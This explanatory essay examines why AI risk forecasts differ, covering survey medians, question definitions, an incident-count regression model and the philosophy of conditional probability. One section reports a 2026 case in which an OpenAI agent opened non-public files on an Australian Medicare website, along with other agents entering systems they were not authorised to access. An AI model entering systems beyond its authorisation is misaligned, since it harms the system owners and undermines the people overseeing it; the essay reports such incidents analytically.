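# AI risk forecasts that rest on different background information

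## What a probability forecast of an AI incident says

A probability forecast of an AI incident is someone's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an AI system is to cause a stated harm by a stated date. Survey institutes, forecasting websites and individual researchers publish such forecasts for events ranging from an expensive cyberattack to human extinction, and their estimates differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gathers several public estimates of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are just giving "their gut feeling".

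Some of this spread may arise because the forecasters know or assume different things. On one view in the philosophy of probability, every probability is relative to the information behind it, so probabilities based on different information need not contradict each other. Whether this view reconciles two AI forecasts depends on exactly how they differ, so it helps to look first at the parts of a forecast.

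### Event, deadline and background

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

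The event and the deadline are specified in the question, so they were the same for everyone who answered. The third part of a forecast is the background, which is everything the forecaster takes as given when stating the probability. The institute could not specify the background in the question because respondents differed in the incidents they had read about, the systems they had used, and their guesses about regulation.

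Even the event is harder to define than one might expect. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the rules of a betting question about an AI disaster that costs $1 billion. Each death counts as $10 million, so an accident that kills 100 people qualifies even if it damages no property. Only direct damage counts, so if the accident ruins a company's reputation and its market value falls by $5 billion, that loss is excluded.

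The examples from here on use an invented case. Let A be the event that in 2027 an AI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself) causes at least $100 million of damage in systems it was not authorised to enter. Three people forecast A. Ben knows only the public record (K). Ana knows K and has also read an unpublished test report (E). Chen knows K and has read a different unpublished report (F).

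| Forecaster | Background | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | K | 5% |
| Ana | K and E | 30% |
| Chen | K and F | 10% |

We write Ben's number as P(A|K) = 0.05 and read P(A|K) as "the probability of A given K". Ana's is P(A|K & E) = 0.30 and Chen's is P(A|K & F) = 0.10.

### The rules the numbers obey

A probability given some condition is a conditional probability, and the usual way to calculate it is the ratio formula:

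P(A|B) = P(A & B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is above zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses the example of a randomly chosen American, J. Doe, who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day died during the year, so the probability that Doe died is 0.87%. If we also know that Doe was 75 or older, the probability is 8.2%, because 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people of that age died. The second probability is more than nine times the first, even though both are about the same person and year, because the background information changed.

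The order of the two letters matters. The probability that Doe died, given that Doe was old, is 8.2%, but the probability that Doe was old, given that Doe died, is 57%, because 1.36 million of the 2.4 million people who died were old.

The law of total probability runs from conditional probabilities back to an overall one. It is a weighted average:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B).

About 6% of Americans were 75 or older and faced a risk of 8.2%, while the other 94% faced a risk of about 0.4%. The average of these two risks, weighted by population share, is the 0.87% the example began with.

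Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

new odds = old odds × P(E|A) / P(E|not A).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true as it is if A is false. Doe's odds of dying start at about 1 to 114. Being 75 or older was about ten times as common among those who died (57%) as among those who lived (5.6%). Multiplying the odds by ten gives roughly 1 to 11, the same 8.2% as before. The starting probability, here 0.87%, is called the prior because it is held before a particular piece of evidence arrives. The result of updating on one piece of evidence can be the prior for the next.

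Doe's figures come from counting deaths. Nobody can count the years 2027 in which an AI agent did and did not cause the damage, so Ben's 5% has to be something else, and the most common reading is that it is a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. Credences are personal, but they are not free of rules. A set of them is coherent if it obeys the probability calculus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Someone has a credence of 75% in a claim and 30% in its negation. If credences are fair prices for bets, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and pay $100 between them whatever happens, a certain loss of $5. (The argument has its critics. A person who hates gambling may be very confident of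 something and still refuse the bet.)

Coherence only requires that one person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Ben is coherent if he gives 95% to "not A", and Ana is coherent if she gives it 70%. The rules so far don't require either of them to change their forecast.

### Evidence and supposition

The notation P(A|K) does not show whether K is evidence, which the forecaster has learned and holds to be true, or a supposition, which the forecaster assumes for the sake of the forecast and which may turn out false. Ana's report is evidence, while "if AGI exists by 2100" is a supposition (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). The standard definition covers both, because a credence in A given K is a credence in A on the supposition that K is true, whether or not the person ever learns K.

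Ana has read the report, so she can drop the "given" and act on 30%. But a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 5% probability if AI progresses rapidly cannot drop the "if", and has not yet given a probability for the catastrophe itself. To do that, the forecaster also needs the probability of rapid progress and the probability of catastrophe without it.

Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute show how much a risk forecast can depend on the assumed pace of AI progress. The institute asked experts for the probability, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI as no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and 5% if it is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. By the law of total probability,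 someone who accepts both numbers, ignores the possibilities in between and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely has an overall forecast of 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Someone who agrees with all of this except that they think rapid progress is 75% likely gets 4%.

We can also suppose something in two ways, either as if we had just learned it or as if something from outside had made it true. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) adapts a well-known example about the murder of President Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because we still know that Kennedy died of gunshots. If we suppose instead that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we set that knowledge aside and conclude that Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed.

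*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference with an office building that has a 0.5% chance of a fire. Its alarm detects 98% of fires and has a 15% chance of ringing when there is no fire. If Alice supposes that the alarm is ringing as though she had learned it, her probability of a fire rises from 0.5% to 3.2%. If she supposes that some outside cause set it off, her probability of a fire stays at 0.5%, because the ringing is then not evidence of a fire. Her probability that people will leave the building is 98% either way. The kind of supposition therefore affects her probability for what caused the alarm, but not for what the alarm causes.

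*Supposition and Statistical Models* gives the as-if-learned kind as the standard reading of P(A|B), and the ratio formula fits that reading. But forecasting questions rarely specify which kind is intended. A respondent who hears "AI progress is rapid" as news may naturally infer a cause, such as a race between companies, or a decision by governments not to step in. Those causes could themselves raise the risk. If they do, the gap between 1% and 5% overstates the effect of faster progress alone. The institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

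### Why two numbers differ

Two people can give different probabilities for what looks like the same AI incident because they define the event differently, make different assumptions, have different evidence, or interpret the same evidence differently.

How a question defines an AI incident affects the forecast more than newspaper summaries suggest. In October 2025 Metaculus, a forecasting site, showed two questions about an AI malfunction before 2032. The forecast was 80% for an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and 40% for one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Quoting these as rival estimates of "an AI disaster" would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. Figures for p(doom) are especially hard to compare. Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human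 control over society. Many of the figures also have no deadline.

"Loss of control" can mean different things even when a forecast question sets an exact dollar threshold. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is a small play-money market on an incident causing over $100 million in damage during 2026, which is close to the invented A. Its price implied a 25% chance, but so few people traded that this is weak evidence. Under its wording, an AI system that works in ways its developers did not intend can count as "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reserves the term for models that depart from their authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. An agent that wrecks a company's servers for an hour until an engineer shuts it off could fit Manifold's description but not the institute's.

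Survey organisers sometimes accidentally report probabilities for a different event from the one they asked about. In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It had asked respondents what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone who was certain of slow progress but expected a fifth of the panel to choose another scenario should have answered 80% for slow progress, not 100%. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misunderstood the question too. The institute corrected its report's wording and maintained that the main findings stood.

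Forecasts that rest on different assumptions are easy to tell apart when the assumptions are stated, but people tend to leave them out when quoting the forecasts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in two scenarios, one with business as usual and one in which people take practical steps to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, they judged that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic results, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. A reader who expects governments and companies to respond could accept all of these ratings and still give lower probabilities. A reader who has in mind the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe from the other survey could do the same, but would be forecasting a different event.

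Ana, Ben and Chen are examples of forecasters with different evidence. They are forecasting the same event, and none of their forecasts is conditional on an assumption. Ana has read something that Ben has not, and Chen has read something that neither of the others has.

People can also disagree when they have the same evidence. Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8. An onlooker who thinks the stranger picked at random starts at odds of 1 to 2 for the two-headed coin and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. Another, who thinks the stranger is honest, starts at 1 to 16 and ends at 1 to 2, or about 33%. They use the same likelihood ratio and differ only in their priors, both of which are coherent. Subjective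 Bayesians permit every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians hold that a prior must also be free of bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

An AI test report is harder to interpret than coin tosses, because nobody knows the equivalent of "one time in eight", which is how often a laboratory would produce a report as alarming as Ana's if no incident were on the way. Two careful readers could disagree about that frequency as well as about the prior. Two forecasters disagree about what the evidence shows only in a case like this, where the event, the suppositions and the evidence are all the same.

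We can't tell from the numbers alone whether such a disagreement is also present. Ben might go to 30% if he read Ana's report, or he might give it little weight and go to 8%. Ana might already have been at 25% before she read it. If each of them stated their background information with the number, Ben's forecast would become "5%, given K", Ana's "30%, given K and E" and Chen's "10%, given K and F". Would that remove the conflict between them?

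## What published AI forecasts take for granted

We invented Ana, Ben and Chen, so we can state their backgrounds in a few letters. For a published forecast, a reader has to piece together the background from the wording of the question, the date of the survey and, if the forecast comes from a statistical model, how the data was collected.

### The condition behind a median date

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. It also asked when this will happen, if it does happen before 2100. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100,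 and the median expert thought there was a one-in-five chance that it won't.

We can remove the supposition by multiplying. If p is the probability of agreement before 2100, and G(t) is the probability of agreement by year t given that it comes before 2100, then

P(agreement by t) = p × G(t).

The law of total probability normally has a second term, but it is zero here because a panel that doesn't agree before 2100 can't have agreed by 2050.

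| Year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without the "if" |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's figures imply a probability of about 40% by 2050. The unconditional median is the year when 0.8 × G(t) reaches 50%, so G(t) must reach 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the curve rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the median is 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80% to the first question but answered 2047 to the second, which implies a probability of about 40% by 2047. Someone who gives the first question less than 50% has no unconditional median before 2100, even if their conditional date is 2035.

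In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major AI risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050. The Institute also asked when the event would happen if it did happen, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would be by 2035. These timing forecasts also have to be multiplied by the 62% chance that the event happens, which gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

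All of these products are approximate, because they multiply one panel median by another and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panellist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if so | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the last column, which is the number we want, is 24%. If the three had given 50%, 80% and 30% in the middle column, the first two medians would stay the same, but the last column's median would be about 48%. The error can grow in risk arguments that multiply a chain of such steps.

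The solution is to do the arithmetic for each respondent before taking the median. The institute did this to estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% to a catastrophe from any cause. The institute divided each respondent's first answer by their second and found a median share of 67%. This happens to match 10 divided by 15, but nobody outside the institute could have known that it would without the individual answers.

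A median also doesn't show how far apart the panellists are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the experts gave a median probability of 60% that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less, according to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results.

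### Suppositions that are harder to remove

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older expert survey whose answer options begin at 2012, asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to give the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely. The overall median was 2040. Such a machine could also arrive despite a disruption, so an overall forecast has to include that case. For example, a respondent might give 50% by 2040 if science carries on, think a major disruption is 20% likely, and give 10% by 2040 if one occurred. Their overall forecast would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The survey question yields only the first of these numbers, so a reader can't calculate the overall forecast. Forecasts that assume no slowdown or no safeguards have the same form.

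Respondents may also find a supposition hard to believe. In the institute's first survey, even the "slow" scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. A commenter on titotal's post gave the slow scenario's capabilities less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by then, and pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. One in a thousand looks extreme, but anyone who expects even slower progress than the slow scenario has the same problem. Their risk forecast "if progress is slow" is for a world where AI advances faster than they expect, and the survey doesn't collect the forecast they would actually act on.

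The AGI date also assumes that the panel will recognise AGI when it arrives. An example from titotal shows how much a forecast of a panel's verdict can differ from a forecast of the event itself. Someone thinks that rapid AI progress is 23% likely. They think there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. They should then give a probability of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% that most of the panel will call it rapid. With AGI, the gap could also go the other way, because panellists might argue for years about a system that already meets the definition.

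The institute still has good reason to ask about the panel, because the organisers can count its votes in 2030 and check whose forecasts were accurate, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts this and would like the survey to ask both questions.

### AGI, extinction and disempowerment

In the 2026 survey, an AGI is an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. It doesn't need a body. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus' definition of AGI, which requires some robotics but not the ability to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas. Their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 superforecasters' median was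 about 40% by 2047, after converting their conditional forecast to an unconditional one. Because the definition changed between the surveys, we can't tell from the medians how much of the 15-percentage-point rise is due to the new definition and how much to changes in the superforecasters' expectations over those four years.

The choice of target matters even more for risk surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. This covers human extinction, but also futures in which people survive but are permanently disempowered by AI or ruled by a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower definition when it brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to work on their disagreement. It defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or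 a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

Under Grey and Segerie's definition, an existential catastrophe has already happened if AI systems make every important decision and humans can't win back control, even in a rich world of eight billion people. That world doesn't meet the institute's definition, because its population and economy are large.

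"Catastrophe" has a similar problem, because readers could easily mistake two different events for the same one. The institute's threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10%, but they count people affected, and give mass unemployment as a possible example.

| Target | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies |
| Catastrophe, by deaths | More than 10% of people die within five years |
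| Catastrophe, by people affected | Severe harm reaches about 10% of people, but humanity can recover |
| Existential catastrophe, narrow | Extinction, or a collapse that lasts a million years |
| Existential catastrophe, wide | Extinction, permanent disempowerment or permanent totalitarian rule |

The rules of probability connect some of these targets. Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe on either definition, so a coherent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. No such limit applies between deaths and disempowerment, because either can happen without the other. The same person could coherently give 1% to extinction, 4% to a catastrophe by deaths and 12% to an existential catastrophe in the wide sense.

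Real forecasts show gaps of this size. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. A 2021 survey of 44 people who work on long-term AI risk used a much broader outcome, that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. We should expect high numbers from these respondents on any definition, because they had chosen to work on this risk. But their 30% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, since the broader outcome could happen without anyone dying.

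Some surveys leave part of the definition to the respondent. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers about outcomes "as bad as human extinction", so each researcher had to decide what else would be that bad. Depending on how they asked the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a limitation of expert surveys, along with selection bias (the people who answer differ from those who don't) and anchoring (people stay close to a number they have just seen).

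The form of the question can affect the public's answers more than anything in the definition. In the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was about a million times lower. Respondents probably had no settled opinion before they were asked.

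### Forecasts made from incident counts

Statistical models aren't subject to anchoring or guesses about what a question means, but their forecasts rest on other assumptions. One example is a January 2026 forecast based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The model's developers predict that the number of incidents recorded each year will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

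They forecast the yearly total with a Poisson regression. If incidents happen independently of each other, and we expect λ of them in a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of recording exactly n:

P(n incidents) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

The regression estimates how λ changes over time. In its simplest form, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of λ:

log λ(t) = a + b × t.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means λ grows by the same factor, e^b, every year. A sixfold rise over five years works out to about 43% a year, and an elevenfold rise to about 62%. Recorded incidents began to increase sharply around 2021, so the developers let the line bend there. They also gave recent years more weight.

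A logistic regression then forecasts how the total divides into types, such as malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety. It models the odds of each type over time and keeps the shares between 0% and 100% and adding up to 100%. If the first model forecasts 1,000 incidents in a year and the second forecasts that 30% of them will be malicious misuse, the combined forecast is 300 incidents of malicious misuse. To get a range, the developers ran the models many times with slightly different assumptions and kept the middle 90% of the results.

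They also tested the method by fitting it to earlier years and predicting 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that average in every year. The 2024 result is some evidence that the model can follow a surge, though success in one year can't show that the surge will last until 2030.

The developers say that they are forecasting *recorded* incidents. That number is the number of incidents that happen multiplied by the fraction reported. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and 20% are reported, so the database records 200. Five years later, it records 1,200 in a year, a sixfold rise. There may now be 6,000 incidents with 20% reported, or 2,000 with 60% reported. The yearly totals are the same in both cases, so a regression on them can't distinguish the two. One volunteer compiled half of the reports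 in the database, so a change in that person's habits could shift the trend. Data for the newest year are also often incomplete, and the developers scale them up using the typical monthly pattern of reports in earlier years.

The forecast depends just as much on what the database counts as an incident. Grey and Segerie give crashes of self-driving cars and biased hiring software as examples, and the database also counts near misses. Ben can infer very little about A, an intrusion that costs $100 million, from a sixfold rise in all these incidents combined, because A could become more likely while car crashes fall, or less likely while they rise.

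The Poisson model also assumes that incidents are independent, but companies may disclose them in batches. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six new security incidents at once. If one internal review can add that many cases to the record, yearly totals will vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. The developers partly correct for this by widening their ranges to match the model's past errors, but this only helps if future batches are no larger than past ones.

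Finally, the model has no term for new laws, and it assumes that incidents will keep growing without limit, although the developers expect growth to level off once AI is in use everywhere. The full forecast is therefore a 6- to 11-fold rise in recorded incidents if reporting, definitions, policy and the spread of AI all continue as they have since 2021.

### Who knew about the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Together with the news reports, these documents provide an unusually exact record of who had which evidence and when. Dates are in Australian time; in the United States it was still 18 June when the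 agent opened the files.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website, which overlooks the message |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and the country's signals intelligence agency hears of it |
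| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public |

The public learned of the incident 97 days after it happened and about six weeks after OpenAI had documented it. Nobody seems to have known about it for the first 54 days. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI found the incident only because another one, at the AI platform Hugging Face, had led it to review its earlier training and testing. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the company's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the incident. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response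 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Even people who knew of the incident had different accounts of it. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, Anews was reporting OpenAI's statement that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though no patient records. An official who relied on the email would have included "no credentials accessed" in their evidence and had to withdraw it less than three weeks later.

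Other companies' incidents also reached the public late. In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that went back to April. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test. A short Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), dates the intrusion to May and describes it as the first known case of its kind. The month is less certain than the other dates because there is no better source for it. If Anthropic's disclosure is right, there were earlier cases in April, so the Gemini case was the first known only to people who hadn't heard of those.

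Suppose two people forecast A in July, shortly before Anthropic's disclosure. Both think the public record supports odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. One is an outsider with no other information. The other works at a company that has just discovered intrusions by its own agents and hasn't announced them yet. She judges this discovery to be three times as likely if A is going to happen as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The outsider might well agree with her about the factor of three, but he can't apply it to a discovery he hasn't heard of. Neither has made an error, and once the company announces the intrusions, he can do the same multiplication and reach 14% too.

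Working at an AI company would not have been enough to give someone the better forecast. According to OpenAI, its staff had not yet found the Medicare incident in July, so they could not have considered it.

The outsider could still go wrong by reading too much into a lack of reports. Suppose he initially thought there was a 30% chance that an AI agent had broken into a government system in June, and by the end of July he had heard of no such case. If companies always announced these incidents within a month, he could conclude that it hadn't happened. If only one in ten became public that quickly, his probability should fall only to 0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70), or about 28%. The delays of 2026 suggest that the second assumption is closer to the truth.

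The institute's survey on major risks closed on 10 June 2026. The Medicare incident had not happened by then, and the public did not yet know about the April and May incidents. Some panellists may have known more. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of the panel's original 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A median does not reveal whether any of them had heard about an incident at their company.

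The public record can also change while a survey is running. In the survey that produced the AGI dates, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A panellist who gave that answer in April expected the longest task length to more than double by December, while one who gave it on 10 May, having seen the new result, expected a rise of about a tenth.

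## The view that every probability is conditional

A published median doesn't show what each panellist knew. Several philosophers think that leaving out this information makes the probability itself incomplete, not just the reporting. To them, "the probability of A is 5%" is as incomplete as "the station is two kilometres away" when we don't know where the speaker is standing.

### The thesis and its history

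The thesis is that probability is always a function of two propositions, A and K, written P(A|K), and never of A alone, so people who write P(A) have left K unstated.

If that is right, the ratio formula can't be the definition of conditional probability. Its right-hand side, P(A & B) / P(B), contains two unconditional probabilities, and on this view there are none. With the background put back in, it becomes

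P(A|B & K) = P(A & B|K) / P(B|K),

which only relates some conditional probabilities to others. Philosophers who accept this call conditional probability "primitive", meaning that the theory starts from it and doesn't define it through anything simpler.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the thesis its classic form in 1921. He took probability to be a logical relation between two propositions, a weaker version of entailment. If K entails A, then P(A|K) is 1, and if K rules A out, it is 0. Between these extremes, K entails A to some degree. Keynes also made the comparison with distance, arguing that a proposition is no more probable in itself than a place is distant in itself. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, built a theory of scientific inference on the same idea in the 1930s.

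In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to work out degrees of support from the grammatical form of propositions alone, but an example from Nelson Goodman shows why this fails. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form, but our observations clearly support only the claim about green. Climenhaga (2023) writes in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief* that later defenders therefore let the degree depend on what the propositions mean.

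The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar thesis from the opposing view that probabilities are nothing more than credences. He held that each is conditional on the person's psychology and, above all, "on the state of information in which he finds himself at that moment". In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) counts both de Finetti and Keynes as forerunners of his own view. Keynes and de Finetti agreed that every probability has a background, which is a proposition for Keynes and partly a state of mind for de Finetti.

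### Axioms for two places

The standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, describe a function of one argument. No probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The ratio formula then defines conditional probability in terms of these probabilities.

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each reversed this order and wrote axioms for a function with two places. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, compares these systems and extracts a common core, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen. It has three axioms:

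1. If B and C are logically equivalent, then P(A|B) = P(A|C).
2. For any fixed B, the numbers P(A|B) obey Kolmogorov's axioms, and P(B|B) = 1. (As an exception, a condition may give probability 1 to everything. Self-contradictory conditions always do.)
3. P(A & B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|A & C).

The multiplication axiom is the one that relates probabilities based on different background information. Suppose there is a 10% probability, given the public record K, that a test report as alarming as Ana's exists, and a 30% probability of the incident given both K and such a report. Then the probability of the report and the incident together, given K, is 10% × 30% = 3%.

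We can derive the ratio formula by letting C be a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "either it rains or it doesn't". If we write P(A) for the probability of A given a tautology, the multiplication axiom becomes P(A & B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Dividing by P(A), when it is above zero, gives the ratio formula. All the arithmetic on forecasts in the earlier sections therefore gives the same results in both systems.

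The systems differ when the condition A has probability zero. Kolmogorov's formula would then divide by zero, so P(B|A) has no value. The multiplication axiom involves no division and reduces to 0 = 0 × P(B|A), which is true for any value of P(B|A), so the value has to be set some other way. Popper's system guarantees a genuine probability function for every condition with a positive probability. An earlier system by the logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum guarantees one for every condition that doesn't contradict itself. Makinson points out that this generality requires someone to choose the extra values in a principled way, and that the choice may be quite arbitrary.

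### Hájek's case

The axioms show that we can start from conditional probability. Hájek has two arguments that we should.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, begins with a puzzle from the Victorian logician John Venn about how probable it is that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Many fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, but far fewer people with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others, and nothing about him determines which is the right one to use. The same problem arose with J. Doe, who was an American and also an American aged 75 or older.

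The argument has three premises:

1. We can classify any event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.
2. This happens on every interpretation of probability that has enough content to guide us.
3. The interpretations that escape the problem do so by leaving it obscure why anyone should be guided by probabilities.

Hájek concludes that dependence on a class is part of what probability is, so the class belongs inside the function.

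The argument depends most on the second premise, because people usually think the reference class is a problem only for those who identify probabilities with frequencies. But the classical interpretation, which counts equally possible cases, needs a list of cases, and different lists give different answers. The logical interpretation needs a body of evidence. The propensity interpretation, on which a probability is the tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce a result, needs a description of the arrangement. Someone who says that credences should follow frequencies also has to choose a reference class, just as the frequentist does.

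If the conclusion is right, Smith's chances as an Englishman and his chances as a consumptive are two different quantities, and neither is *the* probability. Distance similarly depends on what it is measured from. If a passenger on a moving train claps twice, the claps happen in the same place relative to the train but may be a hundred metres apart relative to the track, and both measurements can be correct.

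Hájek's other argument, from the 2003 paper, is about the ratio formula:

1. If the formula says what conditional probability is, then P(A|B) exists only when P(A & B) and P(B) both have exact values and P(B) is above zero.
2. Some conditional probabilities have obvious values even though these requirements fail.
3. The reverse never happens. Whenever P(A) has a value, the probability of A given a tautology has the same value.

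So we should explain unconditional probability through conditional probability, and not the other way round.

One of his examples is a point drawn at random from the line between 0 and 1. Every point has the same probability, which must be zero. If it were one in a million, the probabilities of a million and one points would add up to more than 1, and any other positive number leads to the same problem. The probability that the point is 1/4, given that it is either 1/4 or 3/4, is surely 1/2, but the formula gives zero divided by zero.

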